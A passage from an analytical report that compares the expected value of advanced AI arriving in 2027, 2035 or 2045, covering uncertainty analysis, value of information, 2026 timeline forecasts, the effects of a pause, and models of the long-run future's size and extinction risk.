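Errors can also offset one another. If Taylor has underestimated the danger of a coup in 2027, then the worlds that avoid one are even more competent than she supposed, so her later inputs for 2027 are too low. With a correlation of −0.2 between every pair of errors, her probability rises to 0.86.

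An error that affects all dates in the same proportion cancels in the ratio between dates, just as the fixed fifth factor does, so it doesn't change the ranking. For example, Taylor's figure for good-enough values is about three and a half times MacAskill's in 2027 and a little over three times his in 2035. At least one of them must be badly wrong about the level, but this hardly affects the comparison, because the ratio between the two dates is 1.14 for her and 1.22 for him.

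Because shared errors cancel, the assumed error of 0.2 is more reasonable than it might look. Suppose the logarithm of each input has an error of 0.4, and the errors for two dates have a correlation of 0.875. The error in their log ratio is then 0.4 × √(2 × (1 − 0.875)) = 0.2. If the errors were uncorrelated, the error in the log ratio would be 0.57, and Taylor's probability that 2035 beats 2027 would drop to 0.59. The reliability of the ranking therefore depends on how well the authors judged the differences between dates.

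A mistake shared by both dates cancels exactly only when it multiplies the input by the same factor at each date. If Taylor's estimates of the risk of extreme concentration are twice the true risk at both dates, the correct chances of avoiding it are 88% in 2027 and 90% in 2035. Their ratio is 1.02 instead of 1.05, so correcting this shared mistake shrinks 2035's advantage.

### Monte Carlo simulation and the Fermi paradox

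Adding variances works for a product when the logarithms of its inputs have bell-shaped errors. It fails when inputs have hard limits, as probabilities do at 100%, or when a model mixes sums and products. Monte Carlo simulation handles these cases. The analyst chooses a range and a distribution for each input, draws a random value from each distribution, and calculates the result for every date. After thousands of repetitions, the share of runs in which 2035 ranks first estimates the probability that it is the best date. With 10,000 runs and a true probability of 0.75, chance typically moves the estimate by less than half a percentage point. If inputs are correlated, the analyst must draw them jointly.

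*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) addresses the puzzle that nobody has seen another civilisation, even though the galaxy has so many stars that others seem almost certain to exist. Scientists usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying single best guesses for several factors, such as the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", by Sandberg and colleagues, gives a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so their product is one in a billion. With that estimate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of having none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine factors at random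 instead, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, but the spread differs. A few draws with several high factors produce thousands of civilisations and pull up the average, while a single very low factor can leave the galaxy empty. In the toy model, half of all draws give an expected number below about 9. The gap between mean and median is far larger with the paper's realistic ranges, which give a mean of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, a median of 0.32, and a 52% chance that the expected number is below one. Uncertainty about how easily life begins is enough to produce most of that chance, which is still 41% when every other factor is set to the most optimistic value in the literature.

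Multiplying best guesses also hides a spread in the estimates of the future, though a smaller one. Suppose the errors in the natural logs of MacAskill's 2035 inputs are independent, with standard deviations of 0.6 for values and 0.5 for reflection and aggregation. His product of 0.068 then has a 90% range of about 0.02 to 0.25, and the top of that range is close to Taylor's estimate.

This spread doesn't by itself make the expected value wrong, because the mean of a product of independent inputs equals the product of their means. The essay *Dissolving AI Risk* applied the Fermi method to survey answers from 42 people about six steps to an AI catastrophe, and reported a headline risk of 1.6%. That figure is the geometric mean of the simulated odds, which gives heavy weight to very low draws. The ordinary average of the simulations was 9.65%. A commenter predicted that this average could be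 found without a simulation, and the essay's author then multiplied the average answers and got 9.74%, attributing the small gap to missing survey data. Another commenter noted that the simulations gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world with a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, so the overall probability can't be 1.6%.

Averages of the inputs are enough to calculate the expected value Taylor and MacAskill want, if the inputs are independent. They aren't enough for the Fermi paradox, where the question is whether the galaxy is empty. If high values of two inputs tend to occur together, the mean of their product is higher than the product of their means. Suppose Taylor's 2035 inputs for values and for reflection and aggregation are averages over many possible worlds, and that across those worlds each has a standard deviation of 0.15 and their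 correlation is 0.5. Her product would then rise from 0.275 to 0.283. No correction is needed if each input is already an average over only the worlds that met the earlier conditions, as her definitions require.

Simulation cannot show whether the chosen input ranges are sensible. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) simulated the chance that Earth would already have received a signal from another civilisation. They drew 100,000 sets of inputs from ranges they call "certainly arbitrary". The median upper bound on the chance was 0.07 if a tenth of stars have a habitable planet and 0.42 if six-tenths do. Most runs gave either a very low or a very high bound, so the median describes few of them. A simulation of the AI estimate would also need an arbitrary range for good-enough values in 2045, since nobody has data to base one on.

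### Dividing the uncertainty between inputs

Once an analyst has put errors on every input, variance-based indices show how much of the uncertainty comes from each. They are also called Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index of an input X for a result Y is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

An input's first-order sensitivity index is the share of the variance in the result that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the input's true value. Its total index also includes the variance from its interactions with other inputs.

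The log ratio between two dates has no interactions, so with independent errors each factor's index is its squared error divided by the sum of the squared errors. Equal errors of 0.2 would give every factor 25%, but an error that large makes no sense for other catastrophes, whose probabilities are all close to 100%. More plausible errors might be 0.10 for concentration of power, 0.02 for other catastrophes, and 0.25 each for values and for reflection and aggregation. The squares add up to 0.1354, so values and reflection each account for 46% of the variance, concentration for 7% and other catastrophes for 0.3%. Taylor's probability that 2035 beats 2027 is 0.77, almost the same as before.

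These shares measure how much each factor adds to the uncertainty about Taylor's advantage for 2035 over 2027, while the contributions found with logarithms measure how much each adds to the advantage itself. Concentration of power supplies 19% of the advantage but only 7% of the uncertainty. A factor with the same value at both dates would add nothing to the advantage but could still be the main source of uncertainty.

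Ordinary Sobol indices can mislead when inputs depend on one another. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) explains that each index then includes some of the effect of the other inputs. One remedy is to treat dependent inputs as a group. For example, an analyst who thinks an open society would improve both values and reflection could report one index for the pair. With the errors above, that index would be 92% if the two are independent and higher if they are positively correlated.

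### What better information would be worth

A large share of the variance doesn't guarantee that an input matters for a decision. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, give the example of three possible sites for storing nuclear waste in Switzerland. Some uncertainties strongly affect the estimated chance that erosion will expose the waste, yet are unlikely to change which site is best. Others have a smaller effect on that chance but are more likely to change the choice. The authors recommend measuring an input's importance by its information value:

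information value = expected value of the best choice after learning the input − expected value of the best choice now

Suppose a funder can lower the chance of AI takeover by one percentage point in either the 2027 or the 2035 scenario, and considers the two equally likely. The benefit is proportional to the value of the future in the chosen scenario. On Taylor's numbers, that value is 0.210 for 2027 and 0.275 for 2035, so the funder chooses 2035.

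Suppose good-enough values in 2035 are either 45% or 85% likely, with equal probability, so the average is still 65%. The 2035 future is worth 0.190 in the low case and 0.359 in the high case. A funder who learned which case was true would switch to 2027 in the low case and get 0.210. The average value with this information is (0.210 + 0.359) ÷ 2 = 0.285, so the information is worth 0.010, a gain of nearly 4%.

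If the uncertain input is instead the chance of avoiding extreme concentration in 2035, and that chance is either 70% or 90%, the 2035 future is worth 0.240 or 0.309. Both are above 0.210, so the funder chooses 2035 either way and learning the true chance is worth nothing. This follows from the break-even table, since 70% is above the break-even value of 61% for concentration, whereas 45% is below the break-even value of 50% for values.

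The value of information depends on the distribution the analyst assumed. A narrower range for values, from 55% to 75%, would have made information about them worthless too. The figure is also an upper bound, as Straub and colleagues note, because real research reduces uncertainty without eliminating it. No study could reveal the exact chance that people with good-enough values will hold power in 2035.

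The value of learning several inputs together also isn't the sum of their separate values. Suppose the chance of avoiding a failure of reflection or aggregation in 2035 is either 45% or 65%. Learning only that, or learning only about concentration, would never change the funder's choice. But if the two inputs are independent, there is a one-in-four chance that both are low, in which case the 2035 future is worth 0.197, less than the 2027 one. Learning both is therefore worth about 0.003, although learning either one alone is worth nothing.

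## From the value of a scenario to a choice of where to act

In the last examples, the funder could lower takeover risk by one percentage point whichever date proved true. The achievable reduction actually differs between dates, so the scenario with the best future may not be the best one to work on. If nobody could change takeover risk in the 2035 scenario, work aimed at that scenario would achieve nothing, however good the future that followed. Forethought defines a strategy's leverage on a timeline as its expected impact if that timeline is the true one. Choosing where to act requires both the leverage on each timeline and the probability of that timeline, and Forethought deliberately leaves the probabilities out of its note.

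### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

Let p be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and V the value of the future if there is none. Expected value is then p × V, and effort can raise either number:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × V

trajectory impact = increase in V × p

Research on keeping AI systems under control mostly raises p, while a safeguard against AI-assisted coups mostly raises V. Suppose p is 0.70 and V is 0.21. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.21 = 0.0021 to expected value. A project that doesn't change takeover risk has to raise V by 0.003 to do as much good, since 0.003 × 0.70 is also 0.0021.

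The two kinds of work have the most impact under different timelines. Takeover impact depends on V, which both Taylor and MacAskill put highest in 2035. Trajectory impact depends on p, which Forethought expects to be higher the later AI arrives, because more people and money will have gone into safety. A slower takeoff also helps, because the most practical safeguards use weaker, trusted AIs to train and monitor stronger ones, and these safeguards work badly when capabilities jump. The best argument that p is higher if AI arrives sooner is that current AIs learn from human writing and so pick up human values fairly easily. AI that arrives soon will probably be built with current methods, while a later kind might be harder to align.

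Forethought tentatively recommends the 2045 scenario for trajectory work, but on weak grounds. Forethought doesn't know whether V will be easier or harder to improve by then. People will understand the problems better and have more resources, but they may have lost their present access to the leading companies, especially if governments or China take the lead. The recommendation therefore depends only on p, which can't exceed 1. Someone who puts p at 0.6 for 2027 can gain at most a factor of 1.67 by aiming at a later date, and losing access could easily outweigh that gain.

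### How much more 2027 has to offer

For takeover work, 2027 has the higher leverage when

risk reduction in 2027 ÷ risk reduction in 2035 > V in 2035 ÷ V in 2027

The right-hand side is 1.29 using Taylor's published values and 1.54 using MacAskill's, or 1.31 and 1.56 when recalculated from their inputs. Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by about 1.3 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good on Taylor's numbers, or by a little over 1.5 points on MacAskill's.

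Forethought finds it plausible that this condition holds for researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start immediately. Short timelines leave little time to train anyone else, so skilled people are the scarce resource. Few projects could absorb tens of billions of dollars in that time, so funders should focus more on 2035, when a slower takeoff might also let them hire as many human-level AI researchers as they could afford.

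Growth in resources strengthens funders' case for focusing on 2035. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by 2.1 to 6.0. But money usually has diminishing returns. If risk reduction grows only with the square root of spending, the multiplier falls to between 1.5 and 2.4, and applying Taylor's values raises it to between 1.9 and 3.2 in favour of 2035. Governments and other philanthropists will also be spending more by then, on a risk that is probably smaller. If that halves what each dollar achieves, the range becomes 0.96 to 1.6, and at the lower end 2027 is slightly ahead even for funders.

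### The 2027 scenario in late 2026

When Forethought published its note in January 2026, some of the best-known forecasters of early AI had just pushed their forecasts back from 2027. *AI 2027*, a scenario released by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, has AI automating coding and then AI research in 2027. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had since moved his timeline to "around 2030". The next month, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

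Their forecasts then moved earlier again. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo then gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly Forethought's milestone, would arrive before 2029. Lifland's median for it was about 2030.

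The big change came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI assistance with research and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this.

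Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. METR's findings were the biggest reason they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50%.

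The 2027 scenario has clearly become more likely since January, but the evidence doesn't settle how likely. METR studied only one company and discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The project's simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but several of them use figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Self-reports are particularly weak evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, while measured progress only doubled. The forecasters also haven't established why their own model was so wrong, which is a reason to make the distribution over dates wider as well as earlier.

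Forecasters outside the project have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. Some experts the blog consulted think the errors amount to one large correlated mistake and expect forecasts to improve. Others suspect that starting from historical base rates, which works well elsewhere, works badly for AI.

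Some people still defend much longer timelines. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *Broad Timelines* for Forethought, has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. His milestone is more demanding, since it requires AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He also wrote before the November revisions, while Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was still 2030.

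### Multiplying by the probabilities

Work that pays off only on one timeline has an expected takeover impact of

P(timeline) × reduction in takeover risk × V

The table shows how many times larger the achievable risk reduction must be in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 scenario for the two to tie. The probabilities are illustrative. The first row is close to Ord's distribution, the second to a median of about 2030, the third to Mowshowitz's view, and the last to the AI Futures Project's. Arrival from 2028 to 2039 counts as the 2035 scenario, and the remaining probability is for arrival after 2039.

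| By end of 2027 | 2028–2039 | Ratio needed, Taylor | Ratio needed, MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 12.3 | 14.7 |
| 15% | 65% | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| 40% | 45% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.65 | 0.78 |

For instance, Taylor's ratio in the third row is (45 ÷ 40) × 1.31 ≈ 1.5. The ratio falls by a factor of about 19 between the first row and the last, while switching between Taylor's values and MacAskill's changes it by only a fifth. A researcher who could do twice as much about takeover risk in 2027 as in 2035 should have aimed at 2035 under the second row's probabilities, but should aim at 2027 under the third row's.

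The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, so estimates that use them should also allow for one. If the chance of automated AI R&D by the end of 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent it by then, the overall chance is 0.75 × 0.60 = 45%. That is closer to the third row than to the last.

The result also depends on where the scenarios are divided. Ord splits Kokotajlo's earlier distribution by presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. If only the current term resembles the 2027 scenario, and the two after it resemble 2035, the ratio needed on Taylor's values is (48 ÷ 28) × 1.31 ≈ 2.2. If the next term also resembles 2027, the ratio needed is (13 ÷ 63) × 1.31 ≈ 0.27. The second grouping seems at least as reasonable, because if AI arrived in 2030, the leading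 companies would probably be the same and there would be few new institutions. That grouping favours work on early scenarios even on Kokotajlo's earlier forecast.

### Planning for a range of dates

Ord objects to choosing a single timeline. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little to prepare for early AI, and should give it more weight than its probability alone would justify. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging against an early arrival and are betting on it.

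Toby Ord's main argument concerns work that takes years to have an effect, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, and he estimates that it has had thousands of times the impact he could have had alone. A book takes about five years to have an effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value, so a quicker project has to be more than 80% as good to beat it. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

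He adds that plans designed for today's world may be useless by 2035, after at least two more US presidential elections, and that people who warned loudly that AI would arrive early may have lost their credibility by then.

The case for concentrating on short timelines is that fewer people are preparing for them, takeover risk is higher, and those who do prepare have unusual influence over the companies involved. Ord accepts the point about neglect and thinks it sometimes matters more than the chance that a project finishes too late. The November forecasts weaken his argument about books much more than his argument for hedging. If the chance of transformative AI within five years is 80% instead of 20%, the book keeps only a fifth of its value, so it has to be five times as good as the quicker project to match it. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than their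 second best, so some slow projects would still be worth choosing.

His calculation assumes that a project is worthless if AI arrives before it is finished. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, disputes this for theoretical research, because even a very incomplete research programme gives early AIs that do research a direction chosen by humans. Charbel-Raphaël replied in a comment that short timelines probably still make such work about a tenth as useful, and that it takes time away from safety work on existing systems. If the project keeps a tenth of its value when AI arrives early, and the chance of early AI is 80%, its expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 28% of its full value instead of 20%.

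Mowshowitz thinks early AI is far more likely than Ord does, but he also wants plans that cover both early and late AI. He rejects any plan that would take too long if the critical events came in 2027, and any plan that has no fallback if they came later. A community can cover both cases more easily than one person can, because it can divide its people between early and late scenarios and each person can specialise.

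### Learning that AI will be late and making it late

This report has so far treated the arrival date as something to predict, but governments and companies could also change it. In Taylor's figures, the future is worth 0.210 if automated AI R&D arrives in 2027 and 0.275, or 31% more, if it arrives in 2035. These are conditional forecasts, so the difference between them is not an estimate of the causal effect of an eight-year delay.

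Astral Codex Ten explains the difference with an election. A bad economy may help the Democrats win and persist after the vote, so a forecaster who expects a weak economy if they win can be right even if their victory does no economic harm. The suggested remedy is to add the hidden causes to the forecast, hold them fixed, and change only the decision in question.

For AI, the main hidden cause is how hard the research is. Calling that difficulty d, the two quantities are

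value given late AI = Σ P(d, given arrival in 2035) × V(2035, d)

value of a pause = Σ P(d) × V(2035 after a pause, d)

The first gives most weight to worlds where AI is hard and takeoff is probably slow. The second leaves the difficulty of AI unchanged, and how the delay came about can also change V.

Suppose AI is easy and automated AI R&D would arrive in 2027, but governments hold it back until 2035. This gives institutions eight years to prepare and China eight years to catch up. But takeoff is still fast when the pause ends, so the example below sets the inputs that depend on both preparation and takeoff speed halfway between Taylor's figures for 2027 and 2035. The risk of extreme concentration after an American victory becomes 16%, the chance of good-enough values 61%, and the chance of successful reflection and aggregation 52.5%. For a joint pause, the example uses Taylor's 2035 figures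 for each country's chance of a decisive advantage. If only the United States pauses, it puts China's chance at 60% and America's at 25%.

| | 2027, no pause | 2035, AI is hard | 2035, joint pause | 2035, US-only pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 76% | 66% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 61% | 61% |
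| No failure of reflection or aggregation | 50% | 55% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Value without AI takeover | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.234 | 0.203 |

For the joint pause, the risk of concentration is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.16 = 0.238, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding it. The joint pause raises the value of the future by 11%, about a third of the apparent gain, and the American pause lowers it by 3%. A table sorted only by date doesn't distinguish between the three futures in which AI arrives in 2035.

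The distinction also affects people who have no say over a pause. If AI is likely to automate its own research in 2027 unless someone intervenes, a world that reaches 2035 without that happening is more likely to be one that paused. If half of those worlds are ones where AI is hard to develop and half are ones with a joint pause, Taylor's value for 2035 would fall to about 0.254, and its lead over the 2027 value would shrink from 31% to 21%.

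None of these values includes any reduction in takeover risk, the main reason most advocates give for a pause. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% in 2027 and a joint pause raises it to 70%, expected value rises by 30%, from 0.60 × 0.210 = 0.126 to 0.70 × 0.234 = 0.164. Even the American pause would match the expected value of not pausing if it raised that chance from 60% to about 62%. To value a pause, one therefore needs to estimate how quickly waiting makes AI safer, which models such as Bostrom's include directly.

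## How large the long-run future is and what a delay costs

A pause that makes AI safer also postpones the benefits of advanced technology. On the impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever exist, the delay loses an astronomical amount of value, but that may be a tiny share of the future's total value. The share depends on how long the future lasts, and estimates of that differ enormously.

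### Lives lost for each second of delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counts the lives that a spacefaring civilisation could support in the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He takes it to have about 10¹³ stars. With very advanced technology, the resources of each star could power about 10⁴² computer operations per second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. So the supercluster could support

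10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ potential lives. A century has about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. He also gives an estimate for readers who doubt that simulated people are possible. It assumes 10¹⁰ biological humans around each star, or 10²³ in total, so each second of delay loses more than 10¹³ lives.

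Bostrom concludes that preventing existential catastrophe matters more than developing technology quickly, although these numbers seem to favour speed. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. Such a catastrophe would lose nearly all of these lives, while a delay would lose only the first few. If the valuable period would last T years and each year is worth about the same, a delay of d years loses d ÷ T of its value.

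Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He doesn't show the calculation, but he notes that galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion years, cutting risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 0.01 × 1 billion = 10 million years, and if the future is longer, it is worth a longer delay.

This calculation treats survival as almost certain. If the chance of survival is p, the break-even delay solves

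(p + 0.01) × (1 − d ÷ T) = p

which gives d ÷ T = 0.01 ÷ (p + 0.01). With p at 50%, the delay comes to almost 20 million years. A percentage point is worth more when survival is less likely, because it is a larger proportional improvement.

### Galaxies moving out of reach

The expansion of the universe leads to a similar conclusion. Because the expansion is accelerating, distant galaxies keep moving beyond the range of any spacecraft that could leave Earth. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that humanity loses access to roughly three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies each year. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, so losing 1% of it would take 50 million years. A delay of a billion years would lose about 20%, and a delay of ten billion years about 80%. These shares hardly depend on how fast the spacecraft travel, but they depend on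 the standard cosmological model being right about the acceleration.

The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* reaches a similar rate without modelling the expansion. The universe is roughly 10 billion years old, so there is little reason to expect cosmic processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of its potential each year. A decade of delay then reduces the attainable value by a billionth. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe reduces the expected value by a thousandth, a million times as much.

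At Ord's rate of one five-billionth a year, an eight-year pause from 2027 to 2035 would lose 1.6 billionths of the reachable galaxies. If the chance of avoiding AI takeover is 60% without the pause, the pause would make up for this loss by raising that chance by about a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Taylor and MacAskill could therefore safely leave the loss out of their estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045.

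The loss from a pause is this small only if the pause ends. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that a civilisation which never builds advanced AI would lose most of its long-term potential. Even a 1% chance of a permanent pause would then mean an expected loss about six million times as large as the loss of galaxies over eight years. Bostrom's conclusion also requires that later lives count nearly as much as earlier ones. At a discount rate of 1% a year, delaying the whole future by eight years would reduce its value by about 8%.

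### How long the future might last

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) gives a range of possible lengths for humanity's future. Humanity has more than 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species, but the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years, and stars will form for trillions. *The discount rate is not zero* gives a much lower estimate, an expected 8,200 more years of human existence. Its author expects dangerous technologies to persist and become easier to obtain.

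The table applies the d ÷ T rule to some of these lengths. It treats survival as nearly certain, as Bostrom's figure does.

| Length of the future | Delay as costly as one percentage point of risk | Risk reduction that repays an eight-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8,200 years | 82 years | 0.1 percentage points |
| 200,000 years | 2,000 years | 0.004 percentage points |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 0.0000008 percentage points |

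An eight-year delay loses fairly little expected value even in the first row. But some of the people most worried about extinction give risk estimates that would imply a much shorter future if the risk never fell.

### A constant risk of extinction

Ord, the philosopher David Thorstad and the researcher Tom Adamczewski have worked on a simple model of this problem. Adamczewski gave an early version in *The expected value of the long-term future* (2017), and Thorstad uses the model in *High risk, low reward* (2023) to challenge the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value.

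Suppose that every century of human existence is worth v, that every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and that nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …]

Multiplying both sides by (1 − r) gives the same series without its first term, so (1 − r)V = V − v(1 − r). Solving for V gives

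V = v(1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth 999 centuries like this one if the risk is 0.1% per century, but only four if the risk is 20%. Many experts have suggested a risk close to 20%. Thorstad cites Ord's estimate of one in six by 2100 and a median estimate of 19% from participants at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks.

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survivors get the value of this century plus a future worth V, which together make v + v(1 − r) ÷ r = v ÷ r. The gain is therefore

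f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

If later centuries are just as dangerous as this one, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, halving it raises the chance of survival by more, but the future after this century is worth less because it is also more dangerous, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only one century.

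Measured in percentage points, the result is worse for people who think the risk is high. At 20% per century, one percentage point is a twentieth of the risk, so removing it gains 0.05v, or five years of full value, whereas Bostrom's comparison gave 10 million years. If each year of delay loses a year of full value, an eight-year pause would have to lower this century's extinction risk by 1.6 percentage points to be worthwhile.

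Thorstad finds that more optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk by 10% gains 0.5v when r is 20%. With quadratic growth, the same cut gains 4.5v. It gains 49,950v with quadratic growth when r is 0.2%, so growth produces enormous values only when the risk is already low. Cutting the risk by 10% in every century, not just this one, gains five-ninths of v when r is 20%.

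### The time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is high now expect it to fall. They accept the time-of-perils hypothesis, which holds that humanity faces a dangerous period after gaining the power to destroy itself, and that the risk will become very low if humanity survives this period.

Let the dangerous period last N centuries, with risk r in each, and let the risk afterwards be s per century. A civilisation that reaches safety has a future worth v(1 − s) ÷ s. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of getting there by f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, so the gain is

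f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s) ÷ s

The first part, which covers the dangerous period, can never exceed v, so any astronomical value must come from the second. The table shows the gain from a 10% cut when r is 20%. The first three rows are Thorstad's. The last applies his formula to Carl Shulman's guess that long-run risk could be one in a million per century. A commenter cites that guess under Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*

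| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 3.0v | 0.1v |
| 0.0001% | 16,000v | 8,200v | 290v | 0.5v |

For two dangerous centuries followed by a 0.1% risk, Thorstad's text gives a gain of 160 centuries, but his table and formula both give 16.

In this model, the length of the dangerous period matters most. If it lasts 50 centuries, civilisation is very unlikely to survive it, so the level of risk afterwards hardly matters. If it ends soon, the gain is nearly proportional to 1 ÷ s, where s is the later risk per century. Bostrom's estimate that a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk is worth a 10-million-year delay therefore implies that a safe civilisation would expect to last a billion years, which requires a later risk of about one in ten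 million per century.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Some writers hope that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united, but he argues that unity would not reduce the risk enough. Several countries already have at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would multiply the population their governments care about by at most twenty, and the hypothesis needs risk to fall by a far larger factor. Others expect richer societies to spend more on safety, but he argues that new technology, rather than consumption, causes most of the danger, and that countries tend to leave one another to pay for protecting the world.

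He leaves the argument about AI for another occasion. It may be the strongest, since a sufficiently capable AI that shared human goals could defend against engineered diseases and hostile AIs, and help people settle other worlds. *Charting the precipice*, by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, breaks this argument into four claims: existential risk is high now and people can reduce it; aligned AI would make it very low and keep it there; the future would then be long and good; and such a future has overwhelming moral weight. It divides these claims into 18 premises and describes a low credence in the whole argument, possibly below 1%, as reasonable.

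That judgment is less damaging than it sounds, because Rethink Priorities gives no probabilities for the separate premises and says that some may be unnecessary. Even a small credence can also dominate an expected-value calculation. A 1% chance that two dangerous centuries will be followed by a risk of one in a million adds 0.01 × 16,000v = 160v to the value of the 10% cut. Someone who rejects that result has to reject either the 1% or the practice of letting improbable outcomes dominate the calculation.

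If AI does end the dangerous period, delaying AI prolongs it. Rethink Priorities cites Ord's estimates that the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century is about 3% from engineered pandemics and another 3% from unforeseen dangers of human origin. At a combined 6% per century, eight more years of exposure would reduce the expected value of the future by 1 − 0.94⁰·⁰⁸, or about 0.5%. That is around three million times the loss from receding galaxies. On the impersonal view, then, most of the expected loss from waiting comes from the chance that humanity dies out in the meantime, and the best date to deploy AI depends on whether waiting reduces the danger from AI by more than that chance.

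### Twenty combinations of risk and growth

Thorstad's model works in centuries, which is too coarse for comparing AI in 2027 with AI in 2035. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for Rethink Priorities, rebuilds the model in years and lets both risk and value change over time. It multiplies each year's value by the chance of surviving that long, then adds up the results for all years to get the value of the future.

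In one example, humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction over the next century, or 0.2229% a year, and the risk then falls to 0.01% a year. If the universe lasts 10,000 years, the expected value of the future is 5,117 years like the present one. Halving the risk for five years raises the chance of surviving them by about 0.11 percentage points per year, or 0.56 in total. Multiplying that by 5,117 gives a gain worth nearly 29 such years.

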